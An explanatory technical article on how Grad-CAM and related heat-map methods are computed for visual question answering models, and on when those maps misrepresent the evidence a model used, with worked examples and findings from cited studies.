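# Grad-CAM heat maps in visual question answering, and when they point at the wrong evidence

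## What does a heat map over the image claim to show?

In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes an image and a question about it in words, such as "What color is the firehydrant?", and returns an answer, such as "red". The answer doesn't show which parts of the image it was based on, so researchers often lay a heat map over the image. The map scores each region by its importance to an output, usually with high scores in red. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most popular methods for making these maps. The method, whose full name is gradient-weighted class activation mapping, also works on image classifiers and captioning models.

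One VQA example from Selvaraju and colleagues is a photograph of a man on the waves, with the question "Is the person riding the waves?" The right answer is yes. They tested three versions of one VQA model, each using a different standard image classifier to process the image (AlexNet, VGG-16 or VGG-19). The AlexNet and VGG-16 versions answered "No", and their heat maps were bright mainly on the person. The VGG-19 version answered "Yes", and its map was bright on the regions around the man. Selvaraju and colleagues say the first two versions got it wrong "as they concentrated on the person mainly, and not the waves".

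Almost anyone looking at those pictures would reach the same conclusion, that the "No" depended on the person and hardly at all on the water, and that this is why the answer was wrong. The second claim holds only if the first does, and the only evidence for the first is the colouring. People outside research also want to draw this kind of conclusion. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a rival way of making heat maps, gives the examples of a radiologist reading a generated report and an auditor checking a claim, who both need to know which part of the image an answer came from.

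### Three kinds of VQA model

The surfing model has the simplest design, a convolutional image network joined to a question encoder. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the grid is only 14 by 14, so each number represents a fair-sized block of the photograph. The question goes through an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and outputs a single vector (a list of numbers). Another layer turns the feature maps into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the same length as the question vector. The model multiplies the two vectors number by number, and a small network uses the result to pick one of 1,000 fixed answers.

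The model gives each of those 1,000 answers a logit, its score before normalisation into probabilities, and picks the answer with the highest logit. By that stage the model has no grid left. Grad-CAM therefore uses the feature maps, the last place where each number still corresponds to a spot in the photograph. For one number in a feature map, the gradient of the logit for "No" is the rate at which that logit changes as the number increases slightly. Grad-CAM weights a layer's feature maps by the gradient of a chosen score, the target score, and adds them up.

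A Grad-CAM map always belongs to one particular answer, because somebody has to choose the target score. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. For the same model and photograph, the map for "red" covers the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covers the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. Each map is meant to show which regions raise the score of one answer, which may not be the answer the model gave, so "where the model looked" is a loose description even when nothing has gone wrong.

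Transformers instead handle everything as tokens, which are vectors that each represent a word or a piece of the image. A patch token represents one small square of the image. Each layer updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions. In a transformer with cross-attention, the token for "waves" can draw heavily on a patch of surf and hardly at all on a patch of sky. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) evaluated several transformer VQA models, including MCAN and OSCAR+. These models use tokens for objects found by a separate detector instead of patch tokens, but they still choose from a set of answers.

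A multimodal language model has no such set. It receives image patches as extra input tokens and writes its answer as text, one token at a time, so it is harder to say what a heat map should explain. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, asked one such model, LLaVA-1.5, who had painted a picture, and it named Leonardo da Vinci in a full sentence. They then blurred the picture completely and measured how probable each token of that sentence remained. The probabilities of words like "was" and "by" hardly changed, because grammar makes them predictable. The later pieces of the name also stayed about as probable, because they could be predicted from its beginning. Only a few tokens depended much on the image, and a heat map for the whole sentence would combine them with tokens that didn't.

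### "Attention map" has two meanings

Papers on these models often use the phrase "attention map", but not always in the same sense. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Knowing Where to Look?*, use it for the attention weights that two VQA models compute while producing an answer. Selvaraju and colleagues, in the caption to their VQA examples, point out how the "attention" changes when the target answer switches from "Yellow" to "Green", although their model has no attention mechanism and the pictures are Grad-CAM maps. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, use the term more broadly, for a popular family of heat-map explanations.

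Attention weights and Grad-CAM maps are different quantities. Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation, and in a model that picks from a fixed set of answers, they are the same whichever answer one asks about. A researcher computes a Grad-CAM map afterwards, for a target score they choose. A large attention weight means that the model mixed in a lot of information from a patch, but later layers may still discard it. *AnswerMap* criticizes attention weights for this reason and gradient methods for a similar one, since both take their numbers from inside the network, before the answer exists. It adds that much of the attention weight falls on attention sinks, tokens whose content matters little to the output. Its experiments include attention but not Grad-CAM, so its claims about Grad-CAM rely on others' findings.

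Reich and colleagues found that attention weights and Grad-CAM can disagree widely about which objects matter. They took UpDn, a VQA model that uses attention over detected objects, and ranked the importance of the objects in each image by attention weight, by Grad-CAM, and by how far the answer's score fell when each object was left out. They then checked how well each ranking put the objects relevant to the question at the top, using only questions where a separate test had indicated that UpDn relied on those objects. The match was 60.9% for attention, 29.8% for leaving objects out and 10.4% for Grad-CAM. A statement like "the model attended to the wrong object" could therefore easily be true of the attention weights and false of the Grad-CAM map, or the reverse, for the same model and questions.

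People still draw the same conclusion as in the surfer example from either one. *VQA with Cascade of Self- and Co-Attention Blocks* (2023) includes a photograph with the question "What color is the wall in back of the desk?" The model answered "green", the colour of the side wall, where its attention weights were high. The caption presents this as a case where "wrong attention leads to incorrect answer prediction".

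### Faithful, plausible and grounded

A heat map is faithful if it correctly shows which regions the model's output depended on, and plausible if it highlights the regions a person would consider relevant. Reich and colleagues draw this distinction for explanations of VQA models in general. It matters because establishing each property requires different evidence.

Judging plausibility requires people, or at least their annotations. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) describes two sources of such annotations. The VQA-HAT dataset has heat maps made by tracking people's mouse movements over an image while they answered a question about it, and the GQA dataset marks the objects that each question depends on. To judge faithfulness, researchers change part of the image and see what happens to the model's output.

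Selvaraju and colleagues tested both plausibility and faithfulness. To test plausibility, they compared Grad-CAM maps from a VQA model with human attention maps for 1,374 question-image pairs. The rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps score zero and identical rankings score one. This is low, although they took it as a sign that the model was surprisingly good at finding the right regions. To test faithfulness, they masked images patch by patch, recorded how the score changed, and compared the result with Grad-CAM. The correlation was 0.254 over 2,510 images, which was higher than for the rival methods they tried but still weak. The networks in this second test were image classifiers with no question to answer, so the result does not apply to the VQA maps in the same paper.

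Someone who finds a map sensible at a glance has judged only its plausibility. An unfaithful map that looks sensible is probably the worst case, because its appearance gives nobody a reason to check it.

A grounded answer depends on the image region that contains the evidence for it. *Sentence Attention Blocks for Answer Grounding* (2023) defines answer grounding as detecting the pixels that can provide evidence for the answer, but then restates this as returning the regions "used to arrive at the answer". These are the same pixels only if the model uses the right evidence, so the two definitions differ for models that answer from the wrong place, which are the ones we want to catch.

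A grounded answer can also be wrong. Reich and colleagues count an answer as grounded if it stays the same when the model gets only the relevant objects and changes when it gets only the irrelevant ones. By that standard, UpDn answered about 42% of questions correctly without grounding and about 10% wrongly with grounding. The first figure may be somewhat too high. If the question is about the colour of a footballer's shirt and the annotation marks one player, the "irrelevant" objects still include his teammates in the same shirt, so the model can get the colour from them. Even so, correctness and grounding differ too often for anyone to infer grounding from a correct answer.

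Selvaraju and colleagues report what looks like a correct answer without grounding. Asked "What is the person hitting?", the AlexNet version of their model answered "Tennis ball", but the map did not highlight the ball. They concluded that the model had guessed from context and might be risky to use. Xing and colleagues describe a similar case with a wrong answer. LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model, gave the colour of a flower as yellow, and the map was bright on the pistil when it should have been bright on the petals. They made that map by searching for the regions whose removal and restoration most affect the answer's probability, so it is more directly connected to the output than a Grad-CAM map, which is the only basis for the tennis-ball conclusion.

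### Two ways to point at the wrong evidence

In the surfer example, "the map points at the wrong evidence" could mean two things. The "No" may have depended on the person, with the model neglecting the water. In that case the map is faithful and the model is at fault. Or the "No" may have depended on something else, and the map is wrong.

One possibility is that the model did rely on the water, but the image network mistook the foam for sand, so the model used the right region and misread it. Another is that the photograph hardly mattered, and "No" was just the most common training answer to questions worded like this one. This tendency is called a language prior. Grad-CAM has no obvious way to show it, because the software rescales each map before display, and the brightest region appears red whether it changed the score a lot or barely at all.

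In all of these stories the reader sees the same photograph, question, "No" and red patch on the man, so the picture can't be used to tell them apart. The map isn't implausible, since the question is partly about the person. It looks wrong because the waves have no colour and the reader knows the answer was wrong.

Grad-CAM can produce mistaken maps in practice, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They built an image classifier on VGG-16, the same design as in one of the failing surfing models, and permanently set some connections to zero so that the bottom 24% of every image could not affect the output. The network still worked reasonably well, with the right category among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time. They then ran Grad-CAM on two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the upper part and another of the same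 kind in the bottom strip. A faithful map would leave that strip blank, but on average the strip held 22.7% of the map's total strength on one set and 21.6% on the other, measured as a ratio of Euclidean norms.

This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a whole feature map, so a filter that matters in one place adds to the heat map wherever it responds. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) had already criticized this averaging and proposed HiResCAM, a variant without it. In the dead-strip experiment, HiResCAM left the strip blank, but it also left blank the rest of the lower 61% of the image, including parts that the network could use. Maps can also fail by leaving areas out, and the surfer's map looked so damning because it left the water dim.

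The dead-strip network was not a VQA model, so 22% is not an error rate for VQA. For the convolutional VQA model, the evidence that maps can mislead is less direct. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) ran Grad-CAM and a competing method, LIFT-CAM, on that kind of model and found that their maps highlight different regions for the same question and answer. When two maps disagree about where the evidence for an answer was, at least one of them misrepresents what the model used.

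The direct check for the surfer would be to paint out the man, ask the question again and see whether the answer is still "No", then do the same with the water. Selvaraju and colleagues masked images this way for their classifiers, but for the surfer they show only the maps.

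## How is Grad-CAM computed for a convolutional model?

To produce the red patch on the surfer, someone picks an answer and a layer of the image network. Software then runs the model once and performs part of a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

### From a logit to a coloured picture

The computation starts with an answer, whose logit we call $y$. Selvaraju and colleagues use this logit rather than the probability the model derives from it. The probability of "No" also rises when the logit of "Yes" falls, so a map made from the probability would mix evidence for one answer with evidence against others. The target score doesn't have to be a logit. For a captioning model, they use the log probability of the whole caption.

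The next step is to choose a layer. Its feature map number $k$ is written $A^k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of that map. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its filters tend to respond to objects and their parts. The fully connected layers after it, in which every output number depends on every input number, lose information about position. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried earlier layers, the maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse at locating the cat. They judged these maps by eye, so the usual choice of layer rests partly on which maps look best.

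The backward pass then gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every number in every feature map, so each feature map now has a second grid of the same size. Grad-CAM averages this grid of gradients into a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells, 196 for a 14 by 14 grid. A large positive $\alpha_k$ means that, averaged over all positions, a stronger response from filter $k$ would raise the logit. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

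$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

The result $L$ is only 14 by 14 cells. The software enlarges it to the size of the photograph by blending neighbouring values, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 before adding colour. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The soft edges of the red patch come from the blending, not from anything the model computed. Thin objects can also disappear from the map. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as a starting point for outlining objects, some bicycles weren't highlighted, which they attributed to the coarse grid.

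Grad-CAM takes far less computation than masking an image patch by patch, which requires a new run of the model for every patch. It also works on a trained model without retraining.

### One photograph, three maps

The VQA model in the fire hydrant example uses the question only after the image network has processed the photograph. The feature maps $A^k$ are therefore the same for the answers "red", "yellow" and "yellow and red", and would be the same for any other question about the photograph. Only the weights $\alpha_k$ change. The heat map for "red" covers the hydrant's body and the one for "yellow" covers its yellow cap, presumably because the filters that respond to the red body get large positive weights for "red" and smaller or negative ones for "yellow".

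"Yellow and red" is a separate entry among the 1,000 answers and has its own logit. Its map covers the whole hydrant, but it isn't the sum of the other two maps, because the model can weight the filters differently for each answer.

Grad-CAM can make a map for an answer the model did not give, such as "yellow", by taking the gradient of that answer's logit. This doesn't change the model's answer, although Selvaraju and colleagues describe the map for "yellow" as what happens when the model is forced to give that answer. The same method could make a map for "Yes" from the AlexNet model that answered "No" about the surfer, and that map might well be bright on the water.

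### What the ReLU and the rescaling remove

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the score of the chosen answer. They argue that negative regions probably belong to something else in the picture. They checked this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without the ReLU, the error rate in locating the labelled object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to keep the ReLU for finding objects, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness because the test measures whether the map covers the object, not whether the model used it.

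The ReLU also makes a region that counted against the answer look the same as one that had no effect, because both come out as zero. The water is dim in the surfer's map for "No", but it may have counted strongly against "No" and been outweighed by other evidence. A cell can even be zero when some filters there strongly support the answer and others strongly oppose it, because Grad-CAM adds up the filters' contributions before applying the ReLU. The dim water is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored the waves.

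Selvaraju and colleagues recover part of this by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging, so that the same formula highlights regions that lower the score. They call these maps counterfactual explanations and show them for a photograph of a cat and a dog. For the surfer, such a map could help distinguish water that lowered the score for "No" from water that made no difference.

In the short version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues describe the rescaling as a step for visualization. It hides how large the raw values were, which does no harm if the reader only compares regions within one map, but makes comparisons between maps unreliable.

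Selvaraju and colleagues relied on the raw values in one of their tests. They made maps for a classifier's five most likely categories and rejected any map whose peak fell below a threshold. A rejection counted as correct if the category was absent from the photograph. They report that Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this test, against 60.30% for a rival method. The rule makes sense only if a low peak is a sign that the object is absent, and a reader can't apply it to the finished picture because every peak there is 1.

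In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues changed a photograph of a dog and a cat very slightly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" fell below one in a quadrillion, but the Grad-CAM maps for those two categories still highlighted the dog and the cat. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to tampering. It also means that a clear, well-placed map can belong to an answer to which the model assigns almost no probability.

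### The older method behind the formula

Grad-CAM extends a method for image classifiers that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, called class activation mapping, or CAM. It needs a classifier with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, the classifier averages each feature map into one number, a step with the name global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a learned weight $w_k$ for the category in question and adds up the products. The score is

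$$y = \sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The two sides are the same sum in a different order. The bracket on the right gives one number per cell, and those numbers form the CAM map. Apart from the constant $1/Z$, they add up to the score, so each cell holds the part of the score that came through it. Zhou and colleagues leave out the bias, a number that some models add to the score and that is the same for every image. As with the hydrant, different outputs give different maps. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' map for "dome" covered the rounded top and their map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

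To get this exactness, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the several fully connected layers at the end of many networks of the time, then retrain. The error rate for the top guess on ImageNet photographs rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for their VGG network and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers reversed most of AlexNet's increase. They also applied CAM to a simple VQA model that scored 55.89% on a standard test, and published a few maps that covered regions relevant to the answers. But CAM doesn't work on the surfing model, which has too many steps between its feature maps and its answer.

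Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using $\alpha_k$ in place of $w_k$. In a classifier with the final layers that CAM needs, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ in every cell of feature map $k$, so averaging it changes nothing. The two maps then differ only by a constant factor, which the rescaling removes. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this and present Grad-CAM as a generalization of CAM. The formula can also be applied to models without those final layers, but there it no longer guarantees that each cell holds its own share of the score.

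### A grid where Grad-CAM picks the wrong corner

A very small network can show the problem. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps, or channels, each 2 by 2. The model computes the answer's logit linearly, multiplying each of the eight activations by its own fixed weight and adding the products. The logit's gradient with respect to each activation is then that activation's weight.

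| Cell | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Share of the logit | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The filter for channel 1 responds only at top left, where the model multiplies its response by zero. A response from this filter at top right or bottom left would have changed the logit. The filter for channel 2 responds at bottom right, where it contributes 2 times 4, or 8. The logit is therefore 8, and all of it comes from bottom right.

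Grad-CAM first averages each channel's gradients, which gives channel 1 a weight of (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2 and channel 2 a weight of 4 / 4 = 1. The map's value is then 2 × 4 = 8 at top left and 1 × 2 = 2 at bottom right. Rescaling changes these values to 1 and 0.25, so the top left is bright red and the bottom right is faint. If the man were at top left and the surf at bottom right, this would look much like the surfer's map, even though the answer depended entirely on the surf.

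The averaging causes the error. Channel 1 matters at two places where its filter found nothing, and the average applies that importance to the one place where the filter did respond. Draelos and Carin make this objection in general form in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Multiplying a whole feature map by one number can scale it or reverse its sign, but the relative pattern stays the same. The scaled map therefore can't show that a filter's response matters in one place and not in another.

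### Multiplying cell by cell

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose instead, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, cell by cell, and only then adds up the channels:

$$L_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for this cell-by-cell multiplication. In the 2 by 2 example, HiResCAM gives 0 at the top left and 8 at the bottom right, matching the column for the share of the logit.

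The two methods agree when the network ends in global average pooling and a linear output. Suppose the small network had that ending, with a gradient of 2 in all four cells of channel 1 and 1 in all four cells of channel 2. The logit would be 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and both methods would correctly give 8 at top left and 2 at bottom right. So the Grad-CAM map in the table is correct for a different network, one that gives a filter's response the same weight wherever it occurs. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as families of classifiers with this ending. For these classifiers, both methods produce the same map at the last convolutional layer.

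The 2 by 2 example is deliberately extreme, so it can't show how common the error is. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a small network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. Its weights are random, except that those for the lower half of the grid are set to zero. They prove that if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero everywhere in the unused half except where the image is completely black. The averaged weights come from the upper half and are as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is positive. The theorem covers only untrained networks, but they checked that the problem survives training with their dead-strip experiment, in which Grad-CAM coloured a part of the image that couldn't affect the output.

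Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 object categories. They removed the pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet, because the two methods would otherwise have produced identical maps. In both modified networks, the maps differed for all 20 categories. Draelos and Carin report this difference as distance from the locations the model used. Their proof guarantees that this distance is zero for HiResCAM, so the experiment measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM.

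They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers who didn't know which method had produced which. For most categories, the workers more often found the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM one bigger 14% of the time, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8 against 29.1 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. For these networks, then, the less faithful method tended to make the more plausible maps, so a reader who chose between the methods by looking at the maps would probably choose the wrong one.

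The error can also make a reasonable model appear to use the wrong evidence. Draelos and Carin show maps from one model for two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans. The HiResCAM maps highlight the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps suggest that the model relied on the heart and the body wall. If HiResCAM is right, a doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would blame the model for an error in the maps. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

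### What the HiResCAM proof assumes

HiResCAM is provably faithful if the map comes from the last convolutional layer and exactly one fully connected layer lies between that layer and the scores. Each score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, so the gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. HiResCAM multiplies the activations by these gradients, so its map shows the terms of the weighted sum before the model's final addition.

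The surfing model doesn't meet the second condition, because it multiplies the image and question vectors and passes the result through a small network of several layers. With the multiplication alone, the logit could still be a weighted sum of activations, because a fixed question only rescales the image vector. But the small network contains nonlinear steps, so a gradient describes the effect of a slight change and may be a poor guide to what happens when the evidence disappears.

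The 2 by 2 example can show this too. Suppose a later layer caps the logit at 6, which a network can do with a ReLU and some subtraction. The weighted sum is still 8, so the logit is 6 and stays at 6 if any activation changes slightly. Every gradient is therefore zero, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give a blank map, even though removing the bottom-right activation would lower the logit from 6 to 0.

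Pooling doesn't solve this. If a VQA model averaged each feature map into one number before combining it with the question, every cell of a feature map would have the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would agree whatever the later layers did. With the cap in place, both would produce a blank map. Agreement between the two methods therefore shows that averaging the gradients did no harm in that case, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful.

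Even where the proof applies, it has a further limit, because it concerns cells of the feature maps, and a cell draws on a larger area of the photograph than the block it covers in the enlarged map. HiResCAM therefore blanked more of the photograph than the dead strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had cut the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows, but cells in the rows above still received information from further down the image through the earlier convolutions. HiResCAM correctly gave zero to all nine rows, but enlarging the map spread those zeros over parts of the photograph that the network could use.

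Draelos and Carin say that for networks with several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is certain to highlight only relevant places, and that they knew of no gradient method that was certain to do so for every convolutional network. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network that meets the conditions of their guarantee. Someone who already has the surfing model would have to rebuild it to meet them. If HiResCAM put the evidence for "No" on the water and Grad-CAM put it on the man, the proof wouldn't settle which map was right.

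## How is Grad-CAM computed for a transformer model?

Grad-CAM's formula requires feature maps, but a vision transformer, the kind that processes images, has patch tokens instead. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens, each a list of several hundred numbers. Many models add a summary token, which gathers information from the patches and doesn't represent any particular part of the image. In a standard vision transformer classifier, the final step uses only the summary token.

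Software can still imitate feature maps. It takes the first number from each of the 196 patch tokens and places it in a 14 by 14 grid, where its patch was in the photograph. It makes another grid from the second numbers, another from the third, and so on, then treats each grid as a feature map. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, warn that this rearrangement is only for display and doesn't mean that the transformer represents space this way.

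Attention also lets a patch token draw on any other token in every layer, whereas a cell in a convolutional network draws on the area around it. After a few layers, the token from the surfer's position may hold information about water at the edge of the picture. A map that colours this token puts a red patch on the surfer, even if the evidence came from the water.

### Where to take the numbers from

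Each layer of a transformer has two halves. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own attention weights, to mix information between tokens. In the second, a small network processes each token separately. Wall and colleagues list six points in a layer whose values could be used to compute a heat map: the tokens entering the attention step, the attention weights, the output of each head, the tokens entering the small network, the output of that network, and the output of the whole layer.

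A map made from attention weights reflects how much of one token was mixed into another, while the other five reflect what the tokens contain. Many papers, and the popular free software library pytorch-grad-cam, use the tokens as they enter the attention step. All the earlier layers have already mixed these tokens, but the current layer has not.

For convolutional models, Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer. In a vision transformer that computes its answer from the summary token, the patch tokens leaving the last layer don't affect any score, so their gradients are zero and averaging them gives a blank map. Wall and colleagues ran ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, on a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier and made maps for the same answer from every layer. The maps from the middle layers often located the dog more convincingly than those from the last. Other maps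 highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf encountered the zero gradients when they needed a Grad-CAM baseline for *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). According to Wall and colleagues, Chefer's team instead used the last layer's attention weights between the summary token and the patches, because this was the best method they had found. Wall and colleagues note that this baseline is only one version of Grad-CAM. A paper that reports beating Grad-CAM on a transformer may therefore have beaten an improvised adaptation that other researchers might not have chosen.

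### Gradients, heads and the grid

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient. In a transformer, each patch token is a vector of numbers, and the direct equivalent is to give each position in the vector one weight, its gradient averaged over all the patches. The alternative is to weight the patch tokens by the gradients at the summary token alone.

The second way avoids a blank map in the last layer, but it colours tokens that can't affect the score. The summary token's gradients aren't zero there, so the formula highlights any patch tokens with large numbers in the positions those gradients weight most heavily. The same squares may have influenced the summary token through attention in earlier layers, but this map doesn't measure that. The Grad-CAM maps that coloured the dead strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' classifier have the same fault.

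Wall and colleagues' collection also includes a method for classifying lung nodules that averages in the other direction, over the numbers within each token, to give one weight per token. They note that the method's paper doesn't explain in detail how the weighted tokens become a picture. Taken literally, the formula adds all the tokens together, which leaves no separate places to colour.

When Grad-CAM uses attention weights, each head has its own set, and which patch is brightest can depend on whether the software adds the heads before or after applying the ReLU. Suppose two heads contribute 3 and −2 at one patch, and 2 and 0 at another. Adding the heads first gives the patches totals of 1 and 2, while applying the ReLU to each head first gives 3 and 2, which makes the first patch brighter instead of the second. Wall and colleagues treat both orders as valid.

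Finally, the software drops the summary token, arranges the patch scores in a grid, enlarges the grid and rescales it. Rescaling can be more misleading here than in a convolutional model, because a late layer may give a nearly blank map, and rescaling makes its largest value bright red.

### One map for each word of the question

The models ALBEF and BLIP process an image and a text together and can score how well the two match. In their cross-attention layers, each text token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the patch tokens. For the question "Is the person riding the waves?", each head has a table of attention weights with a row for each text token and a column for each patch. The layer outputs one vector per text token, and these vectors have no position in the image, so the attention table is the natural place to look for a link between words and patches.

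To make the map, someone first chooses a target score $y$, which can be the score for a match between image and text or the logit of an answer. The backward pass then gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every entry in every table. For word $j$ and patch $i$, the software multiplies each head's attention weight $A^h_{ji}$ by its gradient, counting negative gradients as zero, and averages over the $H$ heads:

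$$M_{ji} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A^h_{ji}\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}\right)$$

The row for "waves", arranged as a grid, is the map for that word. A patch is bright if the token for "waves" attended to it and attending to it slightly more would have raised the score. The map doesn't necessarily show where the waves are. If it is bright on the man, the model may have used the man to interpret the word.

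Although papers call this Grad-CAM, multiplying entry by entry is closer to HiResCAM. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't carry over, though, because further nonlinear layers lie between the attention table and the score. Wall and colleagues also give a version closer to the original Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients along a row into one weight per head before multiplying. That brings back the problem from the 2 by 2 example, because a head that matters at one patch also highlights the other patches to which it assigns large weights.

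Wall and colleagues made separate maps for each word of the caption "A dog on a white bed" in a BLIP model, using the matching score as the target. The maps differed by word and by layer. Middle layers tended to give more compact highlights, while in later layers the maps for many words became diffuse or vanished. When the score comes from a summary token on the text side, the other words have little influence on it in the last layers, so their gradients approach zero. Wall and colleagues describe a variant that takes the head weights from the summary token's gradients and applies them to the attention row of the word being mapped.

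Many papers show one map for the whole text instead. For ALBEF, the usual method takes the third layer of the part that combines image and text, then averages over the heads and the words, so "the" counts as much as "waves". For this reason, IteRPrimE, a method for outlining objects from a description, gives the main words more weight.

In VQA, the choice between the matching score and an answer's score deserves more attention than the choice of layer. If the text is the question alone, a map for the matching score shows which patches make the photograph fit the question. The map is computed before the model answers, so it would be the same whether the answer was yes or no. It can help a system find relevant patches, and Plug-and-Play VQA uses a similar calculation based on the similarity between image and text. But the map can't explain why the answer to the surfing question was "No".

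### When the answer is a sentence

A multimodal language model such as LLaVA-1.5 usually puts the image's patch tokens and the question's tokens into one sequence and applies attention across all of them. Multiplying attention weights by gradients works on this larger attention matrix too. But each answer token has its own logits, so whoever computes the map must choose which tokens it should explain.

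In Xing and colleagues' painter example, LLaVA-1.5's full answer was "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." The table lists five possible target scores for that sentence.

| Target score | What the map would explain |
|---|---|
| Logit of "was" | Why the model continued with a word that the grammar made likely |
| Logit of the first piece of "Leonardo" | Why the model began to name this painter |
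| Logit of the last piece of "Vinci" | Why the model finished a name it had almost completed |
| Sum over all the tokens | All of these at once |
| Only tokens that become much less probable when the picture is blurry | Mainly the choice of painter |

A map for a single token has a clear meaning, but the reader needs to know which token it was. Two maps for the same name could differ because one was computed for the name's first token and the other for its last.

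*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) adapts Attention Guided CAM, Leem and Seo's method for classification, to questions about charts. The target score is the sum of the highest logit at each position in the sequence. The software multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients and adds the results over the heads and over whichever layers the user selects. This produces one map for each token of the question.

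Dong and Crisan say the sum treats each word of the response as a separate classification. However, they define the sequence as the tokens of the image and the question. At most of those positions, the logits predict the next input token, and only the last position predicts the start of the answer. If the software follows that definition, most of the target score has little to do with the answer, so the map can't show only what influenced the answer.

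Xing and colleagues instead select tokens by their dependence on the image. For each answer token $a_t$, they compare its probability with the original picture and with the blurred one:

$$r_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{picture}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred picture})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the question and the earlier answer tokens. For example, $r_t$ would be about 2.1 if a token's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.1, but only 0.02 if it fell from 0.99 to 0.97. The target score is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens whose $r_t$ exceeds a threshold.

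The first token is always left out because it often determines how the rest of the sentence runs. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 began its answer with "Yes" when given the original picture. When the picture was blurred, its answer began "The image is a painting" and named Vincent Van Gogh. Blurring therefore made "Yes" less probable, even though that word doesn't identify the painter.

Xing and colleagues tested the rule on LLaVA-1.5 with their own mapping method. They used deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highlighted regions and measure the effect on the output. On one of three question sets, maps for the selected tokens did better in both tests than maps for the probability of the whole sentence. On the other two, each kind of map did better in one test. The rule makes it clearer what the map explains, but this experiment doesn't show a large or consistent gain in faithfulness.

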